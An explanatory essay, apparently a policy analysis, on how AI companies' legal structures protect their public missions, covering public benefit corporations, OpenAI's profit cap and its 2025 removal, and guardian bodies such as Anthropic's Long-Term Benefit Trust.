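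For a company like Tern, though, the lower threshold removes most of the protection. Before the data center sale, Tern's founders had 1,000 of its 1,900 votes. Under the two-thirds rule, they would have needed 1,267 votes to drop the company's public purpose, including at least 267 from outside investors. Now they can do it alone, since they also elect the board that proposes the change. The founders could write a higher threshold into the charter, but they would have to do so while they still wanted to limit their own power.

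Anthropic's founders couldn't drop its purpose on their own, because a separate trust elects most of the directors, who would have to propose the change. A company can also reword its purpose while keeping the same legal form. In 2021 Anthropic's charter included the phrase "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and Willison found that later versions replaced it. The new wording seems at least as public-spirited, but nobody outside the company had a say in it.

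### Does ordinary company law push directors toward profit?

According to McDonnell and Rozenshtein, directors of Delaware companies are supposed to choose whatever pays shareholders most when safety and profit conflict. Courts give safety-minded managers plenty of leeway, but legal and business norms still encourage managers to concentrate on profit.

The pressure is clearest in a takeover. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, says in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's offer, because it was so far above their advisers' estimate of the company's value. In his view, this would have been true even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum. The directors of a PBC could have taken the public into account.

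Weiss replies that directors of ordinary corporations already have nearly all the freedom they need, so PBC status adds little protection. A dangerous product brings lawsuits, bad publicity and regulators, so directors can usually justify safety spending as a long-term investment. Under the *business judgment rule*, courts don't second-guess informed directors who have no conflict of interest unless they acted in bad faith or quite irrationally. Investors can also promise in advance not to sue over certain decisions. Venture capitalists rarely sue founders anyway, because other founders would hear about it and take their companies elsewhere.

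Weiss is persuasive about everyday decisions at a startup, but less so about a sale for cash, because directors can no longer appeal to the company's long-term interests. He notes that directors in such a sale generally can't put other people's interests ahead of the price shareholders receive. His point about reputation also weakens once a company is listed, since someone who bought Anthropic stock in November doesn't need to stay on good terms with founders.

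Directors of an ordinary corporation are also safest from lawsuits if they never admit to putting the public first. AI companies have been fairly open about doing so. OpenAI said in 2019 that its mission came first "even at the expense of some or all of" its investors' and employees' financial stake. A PBC seems to offer a real but narrow advantage here, because its directors can say they are giving up some profit for the public's sake without the admission deciding a lawsuit against them.

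Neither side thinks PBC status forces directors to serve the public. McDonnell and Rozenshtein warn that a company can use the public as "a mere pretext" while pursuing profit. *Not for Private Gain* called the obligation "toothless in practice". Weiss accepts that description but thinks founders who want an enforceable obligation can create one by contract, whatever the company's legal form. Delaware now expressly allows a corporation to sign agreements that require a shareholder's consent before it takes certain actions. Tern could stay an ordinary corporation and give a safety charity one share and a veto over any sale of the company. To block a sale, the charity would only have to show that Tern had broken the agreement, which is far easier than proving that no sensible person would have approved the deal.

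Weiss concedes that courts haven't tested such vetoes for this purpose. Other shareholders might argue that Tern's directors breached their duties by granting one, or by honoring it when a rich buyer made an offer. PBC status would probably help, because directors who may lawfully favor the public have a better reason to agree to a veto. PBC status may therefore be more useful as support for a contract than on its own.

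### How a mission wears away

Even directors who are free to favor the public may gradually stop doing so. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call this *amoral drift* and trace it to how shareholders respond to takeover bids. Say a bidder offers $120 for shares worth $100 and plans to raise profits by dropping costly safeguards. A shareholder with ten shares would give up the extra $200 to keep the safeguards. But her ten shares will almost never decide the outcome, so refusing would cost her $200 and change nothing. If enough shareholders reason this way, the bid succeeds. Boards that expect such bids drop the safeguards themselves, to keep the share price too high for a bidder to profit.

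Founders who control most of the votes can turn a bidder away, so this account doesn't fit Meta or Anthropic very well. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that the pressure inside AI companies comes from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own a stake in future profits and can't be replaced. A small investor who dislikes a decision can only sell, but if the engineers or the cloud provider leave, the company may not be able to operate.

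In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Sam Altman. No shareholder had elected the directors, and they had no duty to make anyone money, so legally they were about as free from the profit motive as directors can be. Yet they agreed to reinstate him within five days. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft.

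Many of those employees had a lot of money at stake. A sale of employee shares three months later valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. But the chapter presents its account of their motives as speculation, and in their letter the employees accused the board itself of undermining the mission. They may have believed that while also liking their boss and wanting to get rich. Whatever their motives, it is hard to see how a different legal form would have saved the board's decision.

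If pay and ownership cause the drift, a company could try to change what it pays people for. The chapter considers giving employees more shares when the company meets safety goals, but such awards usually pay out after about three years, and some harms may take much longer to appear. It also considers low-interest debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. The new shares would dilute existing shareholders' stakes, so even shareholders who care only about money would have some reason to resist the drift. The main risk the chapter raises is that too few lenders would accept a low return for the sake of a mission. A listed company like Anthropic could at least offer such debt to the general public. Somebody would still have to decide when a company had abandoned its mission, and the founders would presumably dispute that decision.

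### Permission without compulsion

A legislature could impose duties that shareholders can't vote away. Fan and Nguyen want company law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI startup. McDonnell and Rozenshtein discuss a federal charter that every AI developer would need and that a regulator could revoke. A mandatory committee might change little if the same people chose its members. The threat of revocation would be much stronger, but only if the regulator were willing to shut down a very valuable company.

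The legal forms available today mostly allow directors to act for the common good without requiring them to. Suppose Tern is a PBC and turns down a $1 billion contract because the directors think the customer would misuse its model. They can tell shareholders exactly why, and a shareholder who sues will very probably lose. If they instead accept the contract and explain that the money will pay for safety research, a shareholder who sues will very probably lose too, and the people whom the customer harms can't sue Tern for neglecting its purpose. Since the directors are unlikely to lose in court either way, their decision will depend largely on who can remove them and how badly the company needs the money.

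## What became of OpenAI's limit on investor returns?

Directors feel pressure to choose profit partly because their investors' gains have no upper limit. In March 2019 OpenAI tried to weaken that pressure by creating a for-profit arm, which it called a "capped-profit" company, whose investors and employees could earn large but limited returns. Everything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI dropped the limit in October 2025, when investors valued it at about $500 billion, and gave the nonprofit shares instead. OpenAI's limit is still the main attempt anyone has made to cap the profits of an AI company.

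### How the cap worked

The first investors, including the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, could receive up to 100 times what they put in. In TechCrunch's example, someone who invests $10 million reaches the cap once the investment has returned $1 billion, and all further returns go to the nonprofit.

| Total payout on a $10 million investment | Investor keeps | Nonprofit receives |
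| --- | --- | --- |
| $400 million | $400 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $1.5 billion | $1 billion | $500 million |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

Even a hundredfold cap could limit investors' returns. Without dilution, someone who bought in when OpenAI was worth $3 billion would reach the cap at $300 billion, a value OpenAI passed in 2025.

Later investors had different caps. OpenAI negotiated the multiple with each investor and expected it to fall in later rounds as the company made progress (OpenAI, 2019). Microsoft was not part of the first round, according to Fortune (2019). Weiss mentions press rumors that the cap on Microsoft's first $1 billion investment was 20 times. By 2021 Altman was saying the cap was in "single digits now", according to the online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

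OpenAI wanted most of the value it created to reach everyone, and it wanted investors and staff to care less about profit when profit conflicted with safety. To protect the nonprofit's claim, it allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to own a stake in the business, and only directors without a stake could vote on payouts to investors. But OpenAI also warned in its announcement that it "may update our implementation as the world changes".

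### A limit that rises by a fifth each year

In 2023 *The Information* and *The Economist* reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI did not discuss the change publicly, according to the same post. If the increases compound, a cap of 100 times becomes, after *n* years,

100 × 1.2ⁿ.

The investor with $10 million in OpenAI could then receive up to $1.2 billion after one year, $2.5 billion after five and $6.2 billion after ten. After ten years, the nonprofit would get nothing from the $5 billion payout in the last row of the table, instead of $4 billion.

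A stake worth less than such a cap can reach it only by growing faster than 20% a year. If a stake is worth half its cap and grows by 25% a year, which is very fast for a huge company, it needs 17 years to catch up. So the cap would still have limited investors' returns if OpenAI had become enormously valuable within a few years, but perhaps not if that had taken a few decades.

There is a sensible case for letting the cap rise somewhat over time, because an investor close to a fixed cap gains little by waiting and so has a reason to demand payouts early, when the company could use the money. But a rise of 7% a year, roughly what a patient investor might expect elsewhere, would have solved most of that problem and only doubled the cap over ten years.

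### Would a cap change how investors behave?

Weiss doubts that capping profits makes investors more careful. His first objection is that many of them profit in other ways. Deals that included corporate investors supplied 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI startups in 2023, and these investors often want early access to technology or a new customer more than a return on their shares. He cites a survey of 79 corporate venture capital arms in which only 11% put financial aims ahead of strategic ones.

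A cap on the returns from Microsoft's shares wouldn't have limited its profit from selling cloud services to OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that the October 2025 restructuring included a $250 billion cloud contract between the two companies. If Microsoft keeps a tenth of that as profit, it will make $25 billion, which is more than the rumored $20 billion limit on returns from its first investment. Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's research methods until 2030 or until somebody verifies that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), whichever comes first. AGI here means AI that outperforms people across a wide range of tasks.

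The same problem can arise with managers. Weiss points to press reports that OpenAI made or discussed deals with companies in which Altman had a stake, including the fusion energy startup Helion. Even if such deals are fair, a manager stands to gain from them, and no cap on OpenAI's own profits can limit that gain.

This objection is strong against using the cap to change behavior but weaker against using it to share money, because the nonprofit would still collect everything above the limit, whatever the investors' motives. Side deals would reduce the nonprofit's share only if OpenAI overpaid its investors for services or undercharged them for technology, moving profits out of the company before they were counted.

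Weiss's second objection is that an investor close to a cap has little to gain from a good outcome but still loses from a bad one. In his example, a startup called Alpha is worth $100 million and has two equal owners. Juliette has no cap, while Romeo must give anything above his cap to a nonprofit. Alpha's managers want to add a safety feature that is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million, perhaps by preventing lawsuits, or to lower it to $90 million because of its cost. On average, the feature would raise the company's value by $5 million.

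Juliette expects to gain $2.5 million, so she votes yes. If Romeo's cap is $50 million, he gets $50 million when the feature succeeds and $45 million when it fails. He already has $50 million, so he expects to lose $2.5 million and votes no. With a cap of $500 million he would agree with Juliette, and with a cap of $5 million he wouldn't care, because he would receive $5 million whatever happened.

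In Weiss's example the gamble is the safety feature, but often it is the dangerous choice. Suppose Alpha could rush out an untested model, and that gave it an even chance of being worth $200 million or $20 million. The table shows what each party would expect to gain or lose from the two plans if Romeo's cap were $50 million.

| Plan | Juliette, no cap | Romeo, capped at $50 million | Nonprofit |
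| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety feature | +$2.5 million | −$2.5 million | +$5 million |
| Rushed release | +$5 million | −$20 million | +$25 million |

Romeo opposes the rushed release far more strongly than the safety feature. A cap therefore makes an investor cautious about money, and whether that helps or harms the public may depend on the decision. Weiss accepts that a cap helps when the interests of the public and the shareholder differ, provided the cap is low enough to affect the shareholder's expected return.

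The last column shows that the nonprofit gains the most from the rushed release, because it collects the winnings above Romeo's cap and bears none of the losses. Its directors are supposed to think about the mission rather than the money, but OpenAI's structure gave the nonprofit, which represents the public, the strongest financial reason to gamble.

### How OpenAI dropped the cap

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors on the condition that it restructure and remove the profit cap within two years, according to a Reuters report that Weiss cites. In December OpenAI published a plan under which the for-profit arm would become a PBC and run the business by itself, while the nonprofit would own a minority of the shares and fund charitable work in "health care, education, and science". Press reports the next month put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion.

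Opponents appealed to the attorneys general. On April 9, 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations asked California to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Eight days later, the *Not for Private Gain* letter objected to both the removal of the caps and the nonprofit's loss of control. In May OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control but still planned to remove the caps. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent to California ten days after it announced the new plan, OpenAI accused the first group of "serious misconceptions" about its commitment to its founding principles.

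Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened her review in October 2024. Under Delaware law she represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Her office hired the investment bank Moelis to examine the finances. A year later, she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object, in return for commitments. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, the campaign behind the letter, compares the result with the earlier versions. This table draws on that statement.

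| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit on investors' returns | Yes | Not mentioned, and OpenAI later confirmed its removal | None |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2% of the equity, plus everything above the caps | About $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, worth $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | None beyond a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints all the directors and can stop the release of a model |
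| When mission and profit conflict | Mission came first | Directors would balance the two at best | Mission comes first on safety and security, and directors balance the two otherwise |

### What the Foundation got

The right to more shares is a *warrant*, a contract that lets its holder acquire shares if conditions are met. The Foundation gets more shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many. That requires growth of about 16.6% a year and would make OpenAI worth at least $5 trillion. Because the warrant pays out only if the company becomes gigantic, it gives back part of what the Foundation lost when the caps were removed. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the 15-year deadline also gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed over caution. The concern is reasonable, although the old claim on everything above the caps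 gave the nonprofit a similar reason to gamble.

The Foundation's power over directors comes from OpenAI's Class N shares, which only it holds and which carry the sole right to appoint the board. Anthropic also has Class N shares, but those carry almost no votes. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or create most new kinds of shares that vote on directors. The Foundation's board could give up its Class N shares. But it must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or to a charter amendment that weakens those shares, and the state can hire experts to study the change at the Foundation's expense.

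Other shareholders can't appoint directors, but they can help to remove them. A two-thirds vote of shareholders is enough to dismiss up to a third of the board in any 12 months. Dilution slightly weakens the Foundation's control because it makes it easier for the other shareholders to reach two-thirds without the Foundation. If each share has one vote and the Foundation objects, a dismissal would have needed 90% of the other shares when the Foundation owned 26%, and would need 86% at the 22.5% reported for later in 2026.

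The nonprofit also kept its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk rules would allow it. On safety and security questions, the directors of the business must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than Delaware's usual rule for a PBC. But OpenAI hasn't said publicly, in the agreements or elsewhere, exactly which decisions count as safety and security questions, and decisions about lobbying or prices probably don't.

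Some critics thought these powers would mean little in practice. Several told Route Fifty (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California. Critics say it’s full of holes*, 2025) that the for-profit company could still end up in charge. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

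Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the committee, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model and had caused other delays by requesting more data. He said nobody had resisted. That is more than Weissman expected, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the delays lasted or how much money they cost. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that Kolter was still the only Foundation director who didn't also sit on the board of the business. The agreements required at least one more such director by late October 2026, and OpenAI had named nobody by September.

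Kolter was testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Musk helped to found OpenAI, left the nonprofit's board in February 2018 and sued in 2024, first in a California state court and then in federal court. He tried to stop the restructuring, and the case was pending while OpenAI revised its plan. The jury ruled against him in May 2026, which left the settlement in place, so the attorneys general are still the main people who can hold OpenAI to its side of the deal. The verdict doesn't show that the Foundation got a fair price for the caps, since a plaintiff can lose for many reasons.

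### A very rich charity that has spent little

The nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with $167 billion in shares and share rights, more than the net assets of Harvard or the Gates Foundation, according to the *New York Times* report that Slashdot quotes. It gave away $41 million that year, a tiny fraction of $167 billion but almost three times what it had at the start of the year. By the end of the year, it had owned the new shares for only two months.

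The OpenAI Foundation approved $1 billion in grants in the eight months to early December 2026 and paid out several hundred million, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. That is a large sum for a charity that hired its first full-time staff in March, but only 0.6% of what the Foundation owned at the end of 2025. Not For Private Gain compares this pace with the 5% a year that American law expects of private foundations, which would be about $8.4 billion. That rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it isn't legally a private foundation.

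To spend at that rate, the Foundation would have to sell billions of dollars' worth of shares every year, which is harder while OpenAI is unlisted. It may also expect the shares to keep rising, so that waiting would leave it more to give. But Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right, the Foundation's money may do the most good in the next few years, and keeping the shares could be a mistake even if they double in value. The Foundation has pledged $25 billion for curing diseases and protecting society against AI's risks, but it gave no schedule for spending the money when it announced the pledge.

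### Did the public lose by the trade?

Under the old structure, the nonprofit was entitled to a tiny share of profits until investors and employees reached their caps, and to all profits after that. It now has about a quarter of all profits. Which arrangement is better for the nonprofit depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes and on how much investors and employees could have received before reaching their caps, an amount OpenAI has never disclosed.

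For illustration, say their caps added up to $2 trillion and everyone reached the limit at the same time. The next table compares the nonprofit's old claim with a 26% stake, leaving out the warrant and any dilution.

| Total that OpenAI eventually pays its owners | Nonprofit's old claim | 26% stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $40 billion | $520 billion |
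| $2.7 trillion | $700 billion | $700 billion |
| $5 trillion | $3 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The two claims are worth the same when OpenAI pays out *C*/0.74, or about 1.35 times the caps, where *C* is the total of the caps. The new stake is worth more below that payout, often 13 times as much, while the old claim is worth more above it, by a margin that grows quickly. If the $2 trillion total of the caps had risen by 20% a year for ten years, the break-even payout would have risen from $2.7 trillion to $16.7 trillion, so the reported change to the caps could have cost the public more than their removal did.

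The crossing point might also have been much lower. OpenAI may have raised roughly $60 billion under the caps. If the caps averaged ten times the amount invested, investors could have taken up to $600 billion. If we ignore employees, the old claim would then have been worth more once OpenAI had paid out about $810 billion in total, which is close to what investors think the company is worth now.

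Not For Private Gain calls the restructuring "a major loss for the public", though it accepts that the Foundation can start spending sooner. The best argument for its view is that the nonprofit sold the public's claim to profits in extreme outcomes, which were the whole reason for the cap. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that, if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees. If OpenAI earned $10 trillion, investors would keep most of it under the new structure, and the public would probably need the money more than it does today.

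The case for the trade is that the nonprofit's old claim might never have paid anything. The nonprofit would not have received much unless OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history and the caps survived until then. By 2024 the caps were already making it harder to raise money. If OpenAI had kept them and investors had gone elsewhere, it might never have grown large enough for the caps to matter. The Foundation's shares, by contrast, are valuable even if OpenAI is only moderately successful, and the Foundation can sell some of them now to pay for medical research.

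This is a good argument for accepting some exchange, but it doesn't show that 26% was enough. The old claim looked doubtful partly because OpenAI itself had reportedly agreed to loosen the caps, and it would be odd to pay the public less because the people who owed it money kept changing the terms. The nonprofit was also in a weak bargaining position. Its board had fired Altman in November 2023 and taken him back within days, so few people could have expected it to refuse a deal that he and the investors wanted. The attorneys general did some of the bargaining for it, and the final stake was far larger than the one reported in January 2025, partly because OpenAI's value had risen.

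The public probably gained from the change if OpenAI ends up as an ordinary technology giant and lost if it comes to dominate the economy. OpenAI could make this much easier to judge by publishing the number of shares in the warrant and the total it would have owed investors and employees under the old caps.

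## Can independent guardians keep control of an AI company?

OpenAI's cap limited how much its owners could earn. A company can instead let its owners earn without a cap but give some of their votes to a *guardian*, a person or body with no financial stake whose job is to protect the company's public mission. Suppose Tern creates a special share that has no claim on profits but elects two of its three directors, and gives it to a panel of outsiders. The panel's members lose no money if Tern turns down the $1 billion contract, so they can think about the customer rather than the money. But they also lose no money if Tern goes bankrupt, and Tern's investors didn't choose them.

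Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and Harvard doctoral candidate Idan Reiter count only three companies that have let guardians override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, describes their paper, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, and interviews Fried about it. Three cases can't prove much, especially since Ben & Jerry's is not an AI company, but almost every argument about guardians draws on them.

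### Ben & Jerry's against its parent company

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that the brand would have independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For two decades, the directors and Unilever kept their disagreements private. In July 2021, the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel.

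Opponents organized boycotts and filed lawsuits, and several US states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings. Gioino reports that Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week and more than a fifth over six months, a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion. The directors can't have caused the whole loss, because investors also disliked Unilever's attempt to buy GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business, which became public in January 2022, near the end of those six months.

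The directors didn't get what they wanted either. In 2022 Unilever overrode them and gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever later spun off its ice cream businesses, so the directors could no longer cost it money. Unilever also removed the brand's chief executive, and co-founder Jerry Greenfield quit.

Fried complains, correctly, that the directors "couldn't easily be removed", but Unilever turned out not to need to remove them. They had authority over the brand's mission, while Unilever owned the business and could sign contracts for it. The directors may also deserve some credit for their two quiet decades, since a history of public fights wouldn't include anything they talked Unilever out of in private.

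### OpenAI's board against its staff

OpenAI's guardians had much more legal power. The nonprofit's directors controlled the whole business, and investors had no say in choosing them. When the board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors also pressed for his return, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*).

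Fried believes those directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it". They thought Altman couldn't be trusted to run the company safely, but he still runs it without them. Several prominent safety researchers left afterwards and started competing companies. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, and Mira Murati, who briefly replaced him, gave guardians no power at the companies they later founded.

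The dismissal may not have been a failed safety decision, though. Independent reviewers attributed it to a breakdown in trust and said that concern about product safety was not the reason. At Musk's trial in 2026, former directors testified that Altman had misled them. If he did, they had a reason to dismiss him that would apply at any company. They also gave the staff almost no evidence for their accusation, which made it easy for people to side with a boss they knew against directors they didn't.

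Nobody can say how safe OpenAI would be now if the board had not dismissed Altman in 2023, but the episode shows that a legal right to dismiss the chief executive is of little use if the staff will leave with him. Fried doubts that OpenAI's 2025 restructuring changed much. He says that the directors are no more constrained than in 2023 and that Altman selected the current board. He expects no conflict soon but worries that their successors may be less friendly to management. It seems at least as reasonable to worry that guardians chosen by a chief executive will never oppose him.

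### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust as its guardian in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and with no financial interest in the company. The Trust holds Class T shares, which let it elect and remove certain directors but carry no claim on profits and no general vote. The number of those directors was to rise over time, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

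According to a press report quoted under an online critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the Trust elected one of Anthropic's five directors in early 2024. It was due to elect two from that July and three, a majority, from November. The same report says Anthropic's executives picked the first trustees. The trustees now choose their successors, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. According to Zinner, they choose by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

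Four people held the Trust's five posts in October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health specialist who used to help run the charity evaluator GiveWell. The others are Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. None is known mainly for research on AI safety. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

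Since February 2026 the Trust has had the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. The table shows how the seats divide after the listing and who held them in late October.

| Seats | Who elects them | Directors in late October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three | Holders of the general vote, of which the founders have 50.1% | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi |
| Four | The Trust, with an extra approval step for one seat | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |

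Dario Amodei is the chief executive, and his sister Daniela is the president and board chair. Razavi is a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital. Hastings co-founded Netflix, Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and later of General Motors.

The founders' 50.1% comes from a single Class F share, which belongs to a company that the seven co-founders own together. Tern's founders lost their majority when Tern sold more voting shares, but that can't happen to Anthropic's founders because the number of votes attached to their share adjusts to stay at 50.1% of the total. If the founders can't form a majority among themselves, 凤凰网 reports, the share's votes are cast in the same proportions as those of the ordinary shareholders. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, as Rijo found in the documents Anthropic filed with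 its prospectus.

So the founders can fill three seats and the Trust four, which gives the Trust a majority of the seats, but it doesn't fully control one of them. When the Trust names somebody to this "designated" seat, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a vote of Anthropic's employees. They vote with Class E shares, which have no claim on profits and which the founders don't receive. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these shares in September as tie-breakers for some corporate questions.

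The condition covers only one seat, but the majority depends on that seat. If the committee rejects the Trust's choice and the employees agree with the committee, the Trust has only three directors of its own choosing, the same number as the founders. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders and the employees can together overrule the Trust.

Daniela Amodei, a founder of Anthropic, sits on its nominating committee. Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, normally expects this committee to be independent of management, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder elects most of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power to elect a majority. That power is therefore the legal reason a founder can help decide whether the Trust may fill its fourth seat freely.

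The Trust had not filled one of its seats since May, when the software entrepreneur Jay Kreps resigned, leaving three directors on each side. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that the charter in force in early October let the chief executive break ties. For at least four months, then, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would usually have prevailed if the Trust's directors disagreed with the rest. The trustees could have ended this by appointing a director. They may have been looking for the right person, but an investor who needed one more director to control a trillion-dollar company would probably have filled the seat sooner.

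Once most of the founders have left and their special share disappears, public shareholders will have a larger say over the three general seats, and the Trust will no longer face a bloc of founders. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on. Directors will also begin to serve three-year terms, with about a third of the board up for election each year, so a hostile buyer would need longer to replace them.

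### Can investors still abolish the trust?

When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it said a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow as the Trust gained power, but Anthropic didn't give the percentages. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never shown the Trust "would be able to actually do anything that stockholders don't like".

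The power still seemed to exist shortly before the listing. In June 2026 Fried described it as a "kill switch" that let a supermajority of investors end the Trust and remove the directors it had appointed. But loops read the charter that Anthropic adopted in September and found no such provision. Under the charter, the Trust's special share can become an ordinary one only if the Trust and large majorities of several share classes agree. Any way of ending the Trust without its consent had to be in the Trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, also criticizes the Trust's lack of transparency.

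It is unclear whether the power to end the Trust survived the listing. The front pages of Anthropic's prospectus say who elects the directors but not who, if anyone, can end the Trust. The filing allows for the Trust's share to disappear, or to pass to somebody who isn't bound by the mission, in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Directors would then still have to follow the rules about the company's public purpose. So Anthropic thinks the Trust could end, but this doesn't show whether outside investors could end it.

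Fried describes the right as belonging to investors, but even if they kept it on paper, the founders or two suppliers might control it in practice. If the rule counts general votes, no majority or supermajority is possible without the founders, who hold 50.1%. If it counts shares, including those with no general vote, any threshold above roughly 72% would need the agreement of at least one of the two suppliers, Amazon and Google, which together hold about 28%.

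Shareholders have another, narrower right. The Trust's agreement lets Anthropic enforce the Trust's terms, and it gives the same right to groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company for long enough. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, another online post, first described this as a loophole. An independent person then told its author that it was a normal feature of Delaware law and matters only if the trustees break the rules.

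### Is a guardian better if investors can remove it?

Fried and Reiter argue that guardians whom investors can't remove are dangerous to everyone, including the people who appointed them. Such guardians can do great harm without suffering any themselves, so nothing forces them to consider whether a fight is worth having. The investors then look for a way around them, and the mission suffers more than if the guardians had compromised. At Ben & Jerry's the result was permanent sales in Israel, and at OpenAI it was a board without its most safety-minded members.

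A removal power is supposed to prevent this by making guardians careful. Fried told Gioino that he expects guardians to retreat from any plan that investors strongly oppose. He therefore considers Anthropic's structure, as he understood it in June, better than OpenAI's. He still thinks it has a drawback, because management must get one more group to agree before it acts, which can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving company.

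The critics are partly right that a guardian who always backs off isn't guarding anything, but a removable guardian can have some power because removing it is costly. Investors have to organize a vote and explain themselves to the press, and they may lose staff who joined for the mission. If a guardian's decision costs shareholders *c* and removing the guardian costs them *r*, they have a financial reason to remove it only when *c* is greater than *r*. Suppose removing Tern's panel would cost its shareholders $50 million.

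| Panel's decision | Cost to Tern's shareholders | If they can remove the panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay a model for a month of tests | $10 million | They put up with it |
| Turn down a doubtful customer | $40 million | They put up with it |
| Withdraw the best-selling model | $400 million | They remove the panel, or it backs down first |

A removable guardian can therefore insist on cheap precautions but not on very expensive ones. Whether that is enough depends on how much safety costs. If most harm comes from carelessness, a month of tests may prevent much of it. If the main danger comes from the company's most profitable model, the guardian will fail to protect people from it.

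Fried could answer that guardians without a removal clause have also failed when a lot of money was at stake. Unilever bypassed its directors, and OpenAI's employees forced theirs to retreat. On this view, guardians can always be removed somehow, and a written rule just lets them know the limit in advance. This seems to me his strongest point, since OpenAI's directors apparently had no idea how much resistance they would meet. But a written rule also makes removal easier, which lowers *r* and narrows the range of decisions that the guardian can win. Anthropic could raise *r* again by requiring a public explanation and a delay of several months before any vote to end the Trust.

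It also matters who can remove the guardian. Fried assumes that investors will hold the guardian to a reasonable balance between profit and mission. If the founders control removal instead, the guardian answers to the managers it supervises. Anthropic's founders may care more about safety than its investors do, so founder control could make the Trust bolder in some disputes, but it would not help if the founders were the problem.

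Fried says other companies may copy Anthropic if its structure works for 10 or 15 years. If those years pass without public conflict, it would be hard to tell whether the Trust had privately won every important argument or had never started one. Anthropic could help outsiders tell by publishing, perhaps after a year's delay, each case in which the Trust or its directors asked for a change and what happened next.

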